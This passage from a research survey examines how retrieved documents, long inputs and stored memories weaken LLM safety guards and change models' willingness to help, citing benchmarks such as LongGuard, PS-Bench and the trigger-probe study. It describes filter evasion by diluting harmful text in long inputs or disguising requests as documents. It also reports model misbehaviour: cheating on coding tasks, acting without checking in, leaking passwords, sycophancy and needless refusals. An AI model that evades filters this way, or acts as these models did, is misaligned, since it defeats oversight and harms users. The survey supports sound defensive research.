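Errors can rise even when the flip rate falls. Suppose that, with the original prompt, adding documents to 100 harmful queries causes 7 negative flips and 3 positive ones, so the guard misses 4 more queries than it would without documents. If the new prompt leaves 7 negative flips and 1 positive flip, the flip rate drops from 10% to 8%, but the number of extra misses rises from 4 to 6. If it leaves 5 negative flips and 1 positive flip, the negative share of flips rises from 70% to 83%, but the number of extra misses stays at 4. A developer therefore has to compare error rates to know whether the prompt made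 a guard safer.

The instruction also gives attackers an opening. The guard has to infer which part of the message is a document, so an attacker can format a harmful request to look like one. A developer who knows which text came from a search can avoid this by marking that text or withholding it from the filter, as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft allow.

### Tests on newer guards and longer text

The study covers only five guards, and none is newer than 2025. All the documents came from Wikipedia, and one test set, AART, supplied nearly half of the queries. Unlike stored memories, Wikipedia passages contain nothing about the user that might seem to justify a request.

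In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested newer guards on much longer inputs. They placed a short harmful or harmless text at various points in neutral Wikipedia passages and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard configurations, the share of harmful texts the guards caught fell by about 50 points on average. The share of harmless texts they correctly allowed rose by only 1.3 points on average, though it fell for four configurations, which the researchers attribute to answers that no longer followed the required format.

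| Guard | Harmful texts caught at 256 words | At 1,024 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 87.9% | 84.6% | 33.5% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 77.2% | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 7.3% |

This is stronger evidence for a bias towards "safe" than the flip study provides. Noise would have made verdicts on harmless texts less accurate too, but 11 of the 15 configurations allowed more harmless texts as the input grew.

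Five passages of at least 1,000 characters total roughly 800 words or more, so the 1,024-word column is closest to the conditions in the flip study. At that length, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard lost only two or three points. A developer who uses one of them with a few short documents may see little of the problem, but will see more of it in a long session.

Chen and colleagues also separated the effect of dilution from that of length. In a control test, they filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, so it was long but undiluted. Detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points when the added text was harmless. In six of the guards, the share of attention (the weight a model gives to each part of its input) on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. When the researchers removed everything except the harmful text, these guards caught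 70.2% of cases, up from 47.8%. When they instead kept only an equally short piece of random filler, the figure was 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful text was kept.

The type of filler made some difference. Detection by the six guards fell by 41.4 points, from 68.7% to 27.3%, when the filler was real chat conversations, compared with 34.7 points for computer code and 33.0 points for Chinese text. Of the three, chat conversations are the most similar to the memories and earlier turns that an assistant adds to a request.

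One remedy for dilution is to split the input into chunks, judge each one separately and block the request if any chunk is unsafe. With chunk sizes adjusted to the length of the input, this raised the six guards' average F1 score on the main test from 64.9 to 82.0. F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of blocks that were correct, on a scale of 0 to 100. The method requires more computation, and guards that already handled long text well barely improved.

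Chunking may also bring back the kind of block that Famulare reported. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 chunks of 512 words. If each harmless chunk had an independent 1% chance of setting off the guard, the guard would block 47% of harmless inputs of that length. The main test probably understates this problem, because the researchers had removed any filler passage that at least one of a set of guards flagged as unsafe. A real account's memories and connector names are not screened this way, so they may include the kind of passage that the test removed. A chunk containing such a passage would have little neutral text to make the guard less likely to flag it.

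Length can also make a filter less reliable when there is no dilution. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) examines a filter that compares a model's activations at the last token of a prompt with stored activations from 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples. The filter then decides by a vote among the most similar examples. Ronchetti measured how often such a filter ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000.

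The harmful content ran from beginning to end in these long prompts, so harmless text wasn't hiding it. The main problem was that activations change as a prompt grows, and the stored examples were all short. A simpler component that read only the first 256 tokens did much better, scoring 0.811 and 0.758 in tests with two different models. Adding longer examples raised the activation filter's score to 0.722. Scoring the prompt every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest results raised it to 0.828. A developer who expects long inputs therefore has to calibrate the filter on long inputs, even if those inputs never contain a harmful sentence buried in harmless text.

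### What documents do to the answering model

Retrieved documents also affect the main model's decision to help or refuse. In 2025, Bang An, Shiyue Zhang and Mark Dredze found that language models generally gave more unsafe answers when they used retrieval, even with documents that nobody had tampered with. They rated 94.7% of the retrieved documents as safe, so unsafe documents couldn't account for the increase. They suggested that a harmless passage on a dangerous subject might prompt the model to recall harmful information from its training.

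In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this explanation by controlling which documents the model received. They asked five open models the same 346 harmful questions, whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, under each of four conditions. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
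|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer isn't always harmful, so three guard models also rated the responses, and the majority decided. Every model gave the most harmful responses when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so, and Phi was slightly more harmful. Only Qwen remained clearly more harmful. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When given documents on the same topic, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one itself.

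The recall explanation therefore fits Qwen but not models in general. Part of the earlier finding may have a simpler cause. A Wikipedia article that seems harmless as a whole can be rated "safe" and still contain the detail that a harmful question asks for.

Unrelated documents gave the safest results for every model, which rules out length alone as the cause in these tests. But many of the refusals behind those results had little to do with safety. For example, Phi declined one question without documents because the subject was dangerous, but when given gardening articles, it declined because they didn't mention the subject. A developer who tested an assistant with unrelated documents could mistake that kind of refusal for a working safeguard.

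The three judges that rated the answers were themselves guard models, a weakness that the flip study makes more serious. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for one pair and below 0.5 for the other two. On answers about fraud, WildGuard flagged 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found similar broad trends with each judge, but a difference as small as Phi's could depend on which judge they used. They ran the test only once, and they used no commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms.

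In a real product, the two effects combine. Suppose an output filter misses 20% of harmful answers when it doesn't see the documents and 25% when it does, and that each of Ministral's correct answers counts as harmful. Without documents, Ministral answers 26.0% of the questions correctly, so 5.2% of the questions lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user (26.0% × 20%). With documents that contain the answer, the figure rises to 22.7% (90.7% × 25%). Hiding the documents from the filter would reduce it only to 18.1%, because most of the increase comes from the model being more willing or able to answer.

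## Truthful personal memories that make harmful requests look justified: PS-Bench

Unlike most retrieved documents, memories contain facts about the person asking, so they can change how a model interprets that person's purpose. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, describe a failure they call intent legitimation, in which true, harmless memories lead a model to see a harmful request as reasonable for that user.

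In the paper's example, a user called Audrey often talks about hiking. A model without memory refuses when asked how to start a destructive fire. When Audrey's hiking memories are in its context, the model treats the request as a question about campfires and gives instructions. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, her memories raised the share of harmful answers from 1.4% to 5.8%.

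The memories are accurate, and the assistant retrieved them to be helpful. Unlike the attacks on tool descriptions, this involves no tampering, so a filter that searched the memories for malicious text would find none.

### How PS-Bench measures the effect

Guo and colleagues built PS-Bench, a test that sends a model the same harmful request with and without memories. The memories come from ten personas in LoCoMo, a public collection of long conversation histories about hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) each stored the histories in their own way and retrieved three memories per request. The researchers paired each system with five models.

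The 750 requests fell into eight categories: hate speech, self-harm, medical harm, financial crime, abuse, unethical behavior, sexual content and privacy. Every assistant used the same prompt, which asked for a natural, spoken tone. The stateless baseline used that prompt without the personal information, so the tone alone can't explain the differences.

An automatic detector counted a response as harmful only if the model accepted the premise, followed the instruction and gave details that someone could act on. Mentioning the user's hobbies was not enough. To check the detector, two people judged each of 160 responses without knowing which model wrote it or whether it had used memory. The detector's result matched the human verdict on 96.3% of them.

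The detector applies the same standard regardless of who is asking. That is reasonable for a request to help with a crime, but less so for some of the privacy requests. In one, the user asks for their own address, which many people would consider a normal use of memory.

### How much memory raised harmful answers

The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
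|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 24.51% (A-Mem) | 29.33% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.13% | 26.79% (Mem0) | 29.66% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 19.89% (Mem0) | 24.91% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 13.95% (Mem0) | 22.23% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 21.41% (Mem0) | 30.93% (LDAgent) |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Guo and colleagues report relative increases of 15.8% to 243.7%, but the starting rates differ widely. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, from 23.13% to 26.79% (3.7 percentage points). The largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent, from 9.00% to 30.93% (21.9 points). The smallest increase is about the size of the detector's disagreement with people, so it is less certain than the others.

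Stateless tests were a poor guide to how the models compared once they had memory. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. With LDAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them slightly more often, at 30.93% against 28.05% for GPT-4o-mini.

Averages also hide large changes in particular categories. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the self-harm requests without memory and to 39.8% with A-Mem. In the privacy category, rates often changed little because the histories contained no addresses or phone numbers to reveal. When the researchers added invented ones, GPT-4o's rate with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%.

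### Matching themes and the amount of memory

A memory can make a harmful request look justified only if the memory seems to give a reason for the request. Money trouble, for example, could explain a question about cheating on taxes but not a request for insults. To test this, the researchers wrote 50 harmless conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, lack of money and loneliness. They added these to the histories of matching personas and sent the same harmful requests again.

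With GPT-4o and LDAgent, harmful answers increased mainly where the theme matched the category of the request. Where they didn't match, the rate stayed about the same or fell. The average across all categories rose only slightly, from 28.55% to 29.19%, so a longer history wasn't enough to make the model less safe overall.

Guo and colleagues conclude that how well the memories match the request matters, rather than the amount of memory. But the model received three memories per request throughout this test, so the test varied their subject and not their number. In another of their tests, which did vary the number, one memory raised the rate for GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent from 23.13% to 25.05%, three raised it to 28.05% and ten to 31.18%. MemOS showed the same pattern. With LDAgent, the first memory accounted for about a quarter of the increase seen with ten, but it should have accounted for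 most of it if only the best match mattered.

Both factors therefore seem to matter. Retrieving more memories makes it more likely that one suggests an innocent purpose, and several together may give a fuller picture of a harmless person. Adding a written profile of the user's character had a similar effect, raising GPT-4o-mini's rate with MemOS from 28.73% to 35.38%.

The memories don't always need to match the request closely. In one PS-Bench case, a user asked how to modify a pottery kiln to destroy evidence, and the model treated the request as a creative project even though the retrieved memories were about hiking, cycling and camping. Some of the effect may come from friendly, everyday text of any kind. PS-Bench didn't test personas with each other's memories, which would have helped separate this effect from that of memories that match the request.

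The researchers also wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit the personas' lives. On these, Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers 11.35% of the time without memory and 29.26% with MemOS, a bigger increase than on the general requests. But for GPT-4o-mini, memory added about 5 percentage points on the tailored requests and about 6 on the general ones, averaged over three memory systems.

### Detailed and abstract memories

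Mem0 stores short, fairly abstract memories, and it caused the smallest increase in four of the five models. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the memories' lack of detail. A vague note that someone enjoys the outdoors offers less support for a harmful request than an account of a particular camping trip.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The paper's appendix also describes the memories from MemOS and MemU as abstract, yet MemU caused the largest increase in GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. In the appendix's sample retrieval, Mem0 returned notes almost unrelated to the request, such as one that the user would look at a tip. Mem0 may have done less damage because its memories were less relevant.

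Abstract memories can also be more dangerous than detailed ones. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. They invented conversations in which a user defended a mistaken view, then asked models a related question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation, but 41.2% when given Mem0's summary. The summaries often kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's correction.

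*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in notes that models write for themselves. During a minor coding chore, a user told the model that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. Many models recorded this as a general rule. Of 599 such notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. In later high-stakes simulated tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions without checking in 66% to 81% of runs, compared with less than 1% without memory. The original transcripts usually did less harm than the notes.

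Details about where an instruction applies help a model avoid using it elsewhere, but personal details may provide an excuse for a request that the model should refuse no matter who makes it.

### What happens inside the model

Guo and colleagues looked for intent legitimation in the activations of Qwen3-8B. They gave the model clearly harmful requests and ordinary ones, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which its activations varied most. The main direction separated the harmful requests from the ordinary ones.

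The PS-Bench requests lay near the harmful end without memory, but moved toward the ordinary end when memories from A-Mem were added. The researchers take this as evidence that the memories made the requests look more legitimate to the model.

The shift fits that explanation, but it could have a simpler cause. The memories are ordinary conversation, so adding them may move any prompt toward the ordinary end, whatever the model infers about the user's purpose. A stronger test would be to push the activations back along this direction and check whether the refusals return. The analysis covers only one small model and one memory system.

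If the shift is common, it also matters for safety filters. The probes described earlier score requests using a model's activations, so memories that make the model less likely to refuse might also lower a probe's score. The model's refusal and the probe could then both fail on the same request.

### The detect-and-reflect remedy

In the researchers' remedy, a model first reads the request and the retrieved memories and flags any memories that might make the request seem acceptable. It looks for memories that present risky behavior as routine, show closeness or distress, or give the user a job or hobby that would explain the request. It then writes a short reminder not to use personal information to justify unsafe help. The memories stay in the context, so the model can still use them for other purposes.

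The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate without memory was 23.13%. The last column gives its score on questions about past conversations, where higher is better.

| Memory system | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Memory score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.73% | 19.63% | 44.18, 44.94 |
| MemU | 28.46% | 19.40% | 34.71, 34.05 |
| A-Mem | 29.66% | 24.14% | 29.95, 24.38 or 21.16 |

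The remedy lowered the scores of MemOS and MemU on this measure little or not at all. A-Mem's score fell by 19% or 29%, depending on which of two conflicting figures in the paper is right. The remedy also requires a model to do extra work on every request before the user gets an answer.

Guo and colleagues argue that the improvement shows that intent legitimation is the main cause of the problem. But two of the three systems ended up safer than the model without memory, which means the reminder did more than cancel the effect of the memories. On the tailored requests, the rate with A-Mem fell from 35% to about 15%, far below the stateless model's 28%. The reminder probably made the model more cautious in general. Adding a similar reminder to the stateless model would show how much of the gain comes from general caution.

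General caution can make the assistant refuse harmless requests, and the memory score doesn't measure how often this happens. The instructions for writing the reminder also list psychological distress and hopelessness as grounds for refusal, and allow gentle redirection only after the refusal. The assistant could therefore turn away someone who mentions feeling hopeless while asking for ordinary support.

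### PersistBench

Memories can distort answers to harmless questions too. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on two such problems. The first is cross-domain leakage, where a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately affects the answer to an unrelated question. The second is memory-induced sycophancy, where a stored belief or trait leads the model to reinforce the user's bias when the question calls for an objective answer.

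Each problem had 200 test cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 memories. The models received all the memories in their system prompts and answered each question three times. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a model failed the case if any answer scored 3 or more. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and 97.8% for sycophancy (the paper's abstract gives 97%).

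These figures don't mean that assistants with memory go wrong in half or nearly all of their conversations. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of questions and memories that caused failures, then kept the ones that also worked on other models. Counting the worst of three answers raises the rates further. If each answer in every case had the same independent chance p of failing, the failure rate would be

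1 − (1 − p)³

A rate of 53% would then correspond to a 22% chance of failure per answer, and 97.8% to a 72% chance.

The memories appear to cause much of the problem. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Turning memory off also greatly reduced sycophancy. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same kinds of cases with six models and a different judge, and measured average sycophancy at 19.3% without memory and roughly 37% to 45% with it.

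GPT-5.2 did best on both problems, with 4% leakage and 59% sycophancy. A model can keep both rates low by ignoring its memories, so PersistBench includes 100 questions that require them. GPT-4o had 13% leakage but failed 53% of these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had 18% leakage and failed only 2%, so a model can use memories when they are needed and still usually leave them out when they aren't.

Removing memories that don't closely resemble the question can also remove ones the assistant needs. With a strict similarity threshold, average leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small filter to judge whether a memory is appropriate for the request. Unlike detect-and-reflect, the filter works before memories reach the model. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, it cut leakage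 from 27.0% to 3.5% and slightly improved the assistant's score on questions about past conversations.

### Newer models, and evidence in the other direction

PS-Bench tested five models from 2024 and 2025. Zhang and colleagues also tried harmful requests on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Memory again led to more harmful answers, but in that test an attacker had planted the memories.

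Liang and colleagues found that capable recent models still apply harmless memories too widely, though not in every situation. They tested whether notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests would encourage models to cheat on programming tasks that the models couldn't pass honestly. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but left Claude Fable 5's almost unchanged, at 18% and 19%. However, Fable 5 reported flaws in 54% of sound arguments when it had notes from users who had asked for rigorous criticism, compared with at most 4% without memory.

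Personal information can also make a model more likely to refuse. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on 176 multi-step tasks that required tools. Some runs began with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes films and travel. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography.

On harmful tasks, DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the time without a biography, 56.8% with one and 61.9% with the added sentence. GPT-5.2 refused 48.9%, 52.8% and 59.1% of the time under the same conditions. The effects were modest, and many were not statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons.

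PS-Bench found the opposite for DeepSeek-V3.2, which became much less safe with memory. The most likely reason is that the two studies gave the model different kinds of personal information. Yildirim used the same biography for every task, and it gave no reason for doing any of them, while the memory systems in PS-Bench retrieved whatever best fitted each request. The tasks also differed, since Yildirim tested actions with tools and PS-Bench tested written answers. Personal context therefore has no single effect on safety, and a developer would have to test the retrieval system together with the model.

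### When a user's occupation should count

PS-Bench treats any increase in harmful answers as a failure, but a good human adviser does take account of who is asking. A pharmacist may discuss dangerous drug doses with a nurse and be more careful with a stranger. How far a memory should change the answer depends on how well it separates people with harmless purposes from people with harmful ones. Bayes' rule expresses this as

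odds of a harmless purpose, given the memory = odds without it × P(memory | harmless) / P(memory | harmful)

Audrey's hiking should make almost no difference, because people who want to cause a destructive fire may be about as likely to hike as anyone else, which would put the fraction close to 1.

A memory that a user works as a nurse could be real evidence of a harmless purpose. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that someone asking a certain question about drug doses has a harmless purpose. If 20% of harmless askers have such a memory stored but only 2% of harmful ones do, the odds for an asker with the memory are 90 to 1. But if harmful askers learn to mention nursing in advance, and 20% of them do, the odds fall back to 9 to 1. A stored occupation is therefore weak evidence unless someone has verified it, as Anthropic's verification programs try to do. If one wrong answer could be catastrophic,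 odds of 90 to 1 may still not be good enough.

Models respond inconsistently to such claims. Claude Mythos 5.1 sometimes accepts authorization it can't verify, but *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused more harmless requests when the user claimed legal authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, although the claim was the same. A lawyer who explains the purpose of a question to one of these models may therefore get less help than one who doesn't.

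### When a user's vulnerability should count

Context can also reveal that an apparently safe answer is dangerous for a particular person. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, had a judge model rate health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point safety scale. The advice scored about 5 when the judge knew nothing about the user, but about 3 when it knew the circumstances of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with several health or money problems and little support.

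Those users were invented, but *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) later found the same pattern in real conversations. The study collected ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and selected 5,657 health conversations by users who had revealed relevant facts in earlier chats. A judge model rated each conversation twice, once without those facts and once with them.

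About a quarter of the conversations that looked low-risk in isolation became high-risk once the judge knew about the user. Only 6% to 10% moved the other way. Risk ratings for fitness advice changed most, since fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, ChatGPT had often adapted its tone to the user without adding a warning or suggesting that they see a doctor.

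The quarter is an estimate of risk, not a count of people harmed. A judge that reads a list of illnesses may rate any advice more strictly, and giving it another user's list would measure this effect. The profiles also included everything people had disclosed earlier, which ChatGPT may not have had when it answered. Even so, a filter that removed all personal context to prevent intent legitimation would also remove the facts needed to protect these users.

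A model can reasonably take extra care because of a memory that is too weakly supported to justify riskier help. An outdated note about an ulcer leads to an unnecessary warning about fasting, but a false note about an occupation may lead the model to give dangerous instructions to someone who intends to use them.

A model can take extra care without refusing. On Yildirim's harmless tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the time with no biography and 46.0% when the biography mentioned a mental health condition. The additional refusals withheld help without any clear gain in safety. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users said refusals felt invalidating when the model misread their intentions, and one suggested that the model ask a gentle follow-up question instead. A question can help the model find out what support someone needs, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release dangerous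 instructions, because a person with a harmful purpose can lie.

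## Routine memory that builds up over many tasks: the trigger-probe study

PS-Bench compared models with and without memories. An assistant in daily use keeps adding to its memory, so it might handle a request safely in its first week but unsafely six months later, even if nobody has tampered with anything. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this temporal memory contamination, meaning that ordinary memories from earlier tasks gradually make an assistant less safe on later, unrelated ones.

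Counting an assistant's mistakes over time doesn't show whether an increase comes from its growing memory or from changes in its tasks. The researchers had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and counted violations such as leaking private information or making unauthorized promises. The running total climbed as the company's crisis approached, when emails were arriving faster and their subjects were becoming more sensitive. The total also climbed for a copy of the assistant that had no memory, although the assistant with memory committed more violations.

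### Freezing the memory and repeating the questions

The trigger-probe method keeps the questions the same and changes only the memory. The researchers start with an empty memory, let the assistant process a set number of emails, and then freeze the memory. They send a fixed set of test requests, called probes, without saving the probes or the answers. They then build a larger memory from more of the same emails and send the probes again. The main tests used 40 probes, repeated after every 200 emails.

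Each probe also goes to a stateless baseline with the same settings. A violation counts as memory-induced only if it meets three conditions:

- A judge model rates the answer given with memory as unsafe.
- The judge rates the answer given without memory as safe.
- The unsafe content matches something in the memories that the assistant retrieved.

If U(ℓ, m) is 1 when probe m meets all three conditions after ℓ emails, and 0 otherwise, the violation rate is

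q(ℓ) = average of U(ℓ, m) over all probes

Suppose an assistant with memory commits violations on 14 of the 40 probes. If the stateless copy also fails on 4 of those, and 2 others can't be traced to a stored item, 8 remain, so q is 8 out of 40, or 20%.

The second condition applies the but-for test described earlier to the whole memory. The third narrows the cause to particular items and gives some protection against chance differences between the two answers.

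Like a count of negative flips alone, q leaves out any violations that memory prevents.

### Violation rates for office assistants

The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented collections of about 4,000 emails each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. Rates usually rose as the memory grew, by an amount that depended on the design. On the invented emails, four designs that searched widely through old material reached about 30% to 50%. A short-term memory that returned only the latest items stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 5% to 15%, but followed the same general pattern.

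The researchers chose hard probes that at least one memory design had failed in a trial run, so these figures don't estimate how often assistants go wrong in ordinary use. A random set of harmless requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

The order of the emails mattered less than their content. When the researchers shuffled the emails before building the memory, the upward trend remained for several memory designs, but it weakened considerably for MemTree, which organizes memories into a tree of summaries and so depends more on which emails arrive together.

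Al-Tawaha and colleagues associate higher violation rates with broad searches and frequent use of summaries. The evidence for broad searches is stronger. One of the designs with a steep increase, a plain long-term memory, returned only original text, so summaries couldn't have caused its violations.

The judge also labelled too many cases memory-induced. A person checked 855 pairs of answers, agreed with only 81 of the judge's 161 memory-induced labels, and found no cases that the judge had missed. If the same error rate applied throughout, the true rates would be about half the reported ones. By the person's count, memory still more than doubled the number of answers with violations, from 83 (9.7%) to 177 (20.7%).

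The upward trend in the office tests may be less steep than it appears, because the judge's errors may account for some of it. The researchers argue that these errors don't depend on the amount of memory and so can't have created the trend, but their own audit gives some reason to doubt this. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe answers written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If adding memory raises the judge's error rate, adding more might raise it further.

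Some of the violations are also debatable. In one published example, a student asked whether an earlier course could count as a prerequisite, and the assistant requested the syllabus for "CSIS-240". The question didn't name the course, but an earlier message, apparently from the same student, did. The researchers count this as a breach of confidentiality, but many users would consider it a normal use of memory.

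### Leaked, outdated and merged memories

One of the clearer examples is a case of leakage between contexts. An outside committee of creditors asked about the status of a company's portfolio, and the assistant replied that there were 85,088 active deals, a number it had taken from a note meant for internal accounting.

Stale facts in memory can override newer ones. The assistant was replying to an email thread that contained a corrected ZIP code and a request to confirm the postal address, but it used the old code from its memory.

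Summaries can combine facts that were harmless separately. Two emails recorded severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to two employees, and the memory system condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that nobody had approved and that appeared in neither email.

Like the redirected invoices in Microsoft's scenario, these exchanges contain nothing that a weapons or malware classifier would flag. The number of active deals is harmless in a reply to the company's accountants. A filter needs data on where the number came from and who will receive the answer to detect the leak.

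### When access to passwords comes to seem routine

The researchers also tested agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms that let a model use a computer's files, command line and outside services. These agents store their memories as text files. In a typical case, a user asks for a script to check that a system is working, and the agent saves a note about how to run the check. When the user asks for the check again in a later session, the agent follows its note and exposes a password in the process.

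Each of the 20 probes included a note of this kind. The researchers kept the note the same and varied the amount of routine developer work around it, none of it related to the task. They placed unique marker strings in the files that held passwords, so they could detect a leak without a judge model by searching for the markers in the agent's answers, the files it wrote and its tool calls.

The table combines seven pairings of a model and a platform, with 20 probes each.

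| Routine memory added | Probes that exposed a password, out of 140 | Range across the seven pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 tokens | 8 | 0% to 10% |
| 10,000 tokens | 24 | 10% to 25% |
| 20,000 tokens | 28 | 10% to 35% |

This is the study's best evidence that the amount of memory matters, because the risky note was present every time and no agent leaked a password without the added text. Comparisons between models are less certain. With 20,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 leaked passwords in 10% of probes on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, a difference of only four probes. No agent ever pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

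Al-Tawaha and colleagues offer two explanations. Safety instructions may lose influence as other text accumulates, much as harmless filler in *LongGuard* made guard models miss harmful passages. Or access to passwords may have come to seem normal because the added work included settings files and environment variables, where developers often keep them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the extra text became longer and more familiar at the same time. Adding 20,000 tokens of cooking recipes instead would help separate them, since recipes would dilute the safety instructions without making password files seem routine.

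The type of experience an agent stores may matter too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that records of harmless tasks alone could make agents less safe in risky situations. They attribute this to the records mostly describing how to carry out tasks, which strengthens an agent's tendency to act rather than refuse. Agents became even less safe when they also stored and reused records of harmful tasks they had completed. Records of refusals made agents safer, but Zhao and colleagues warn that such records can also make agents less useful.

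### A monitor that reads memories before the model answers

A memory can leak into an answer only if the assistant has retrieved it, so software can check for problems before the model writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the request with each retrieved item. It extracts the people, organizations and details that each mentions, and checks whether they match and whether the item comes from a different context. It also measures how closely the item resembles the request, how old it is and how many sources the retrieved items come from. From these features it predicts whether the answer will contain a memory-induced violation.

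If the monitor predicts a violation, the software can respond in three ways:

- It can remove the suspicious items and let the model use the rest.
- It can have the model answer without any memory.
- It can send the request for verification.

In the severance example, removing the summary would leave the assistant no figure to offer. Answering without memory would have a similar result but might also remove the employee's own details. Verification would let someone with the right authority decide what to promise. The study measured how well the monitor predicts violations, not how well these responses work.

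The monitor's recall, the share of violations it predicted, was 0.970 on the medical emails and 0.984 on the registrar's. Its F1 scores were much lower, at 0.692 and 0.573. Since F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where R is recall and P is the share of correct alerts,

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

This gives about 54% for the medical emails and 40% for the registrar's, so roughly half of the alerts were false alarms. Both percentages are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

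The monitor's false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, also depends on how common violations were in the test. If 20% of the medical cases were violations, the monitor would have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. In ordinary use, violations would probably be much rarer, so false alarms would far outnumber correct alerts, as with the scanner for tool descriptions. At the same error rates, 10,000 requests with 100 violations would produce 97 correct alerts and about 2,060 false ones.

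Removing a memory in response to these false alarms would do less damage than blocking the request, because the user would get a less personal answer but could continue working. Sending all 2,060 requests to a person would be much more disruptive. A company could remove the memory for most alerts and have a person verify only actions such as sending money or releasing records.

The high recall also warrants some caution because the monitor was predicting the judge's labels, and the person who checked those labels rejected about half of them. The tests covered only the two invented office collections, where a mismatch between two patients or two students is a useful clue. A password leak would be harder to predict this way because the agent's own note about a check is relevant when a user asks for that check again.

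### Misleading memories in MemEvoBench

The memories in the trigger-probe study were mostly accurate but used in the wrong situations. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested memories that were themselves misleading. In one pattern, a user reports that coffee relieved a headache. After several similar reports, an assistant may treat coffee as a general remedy and recommend an unsafe amount.

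The benchmark has 108 advice cases, on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 cases that require tools. In each case, the model starts with a mixture of correct and misleading memories. It then answers three related questions in turn, and each answer is saved as a new memory. In some runs, a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers.

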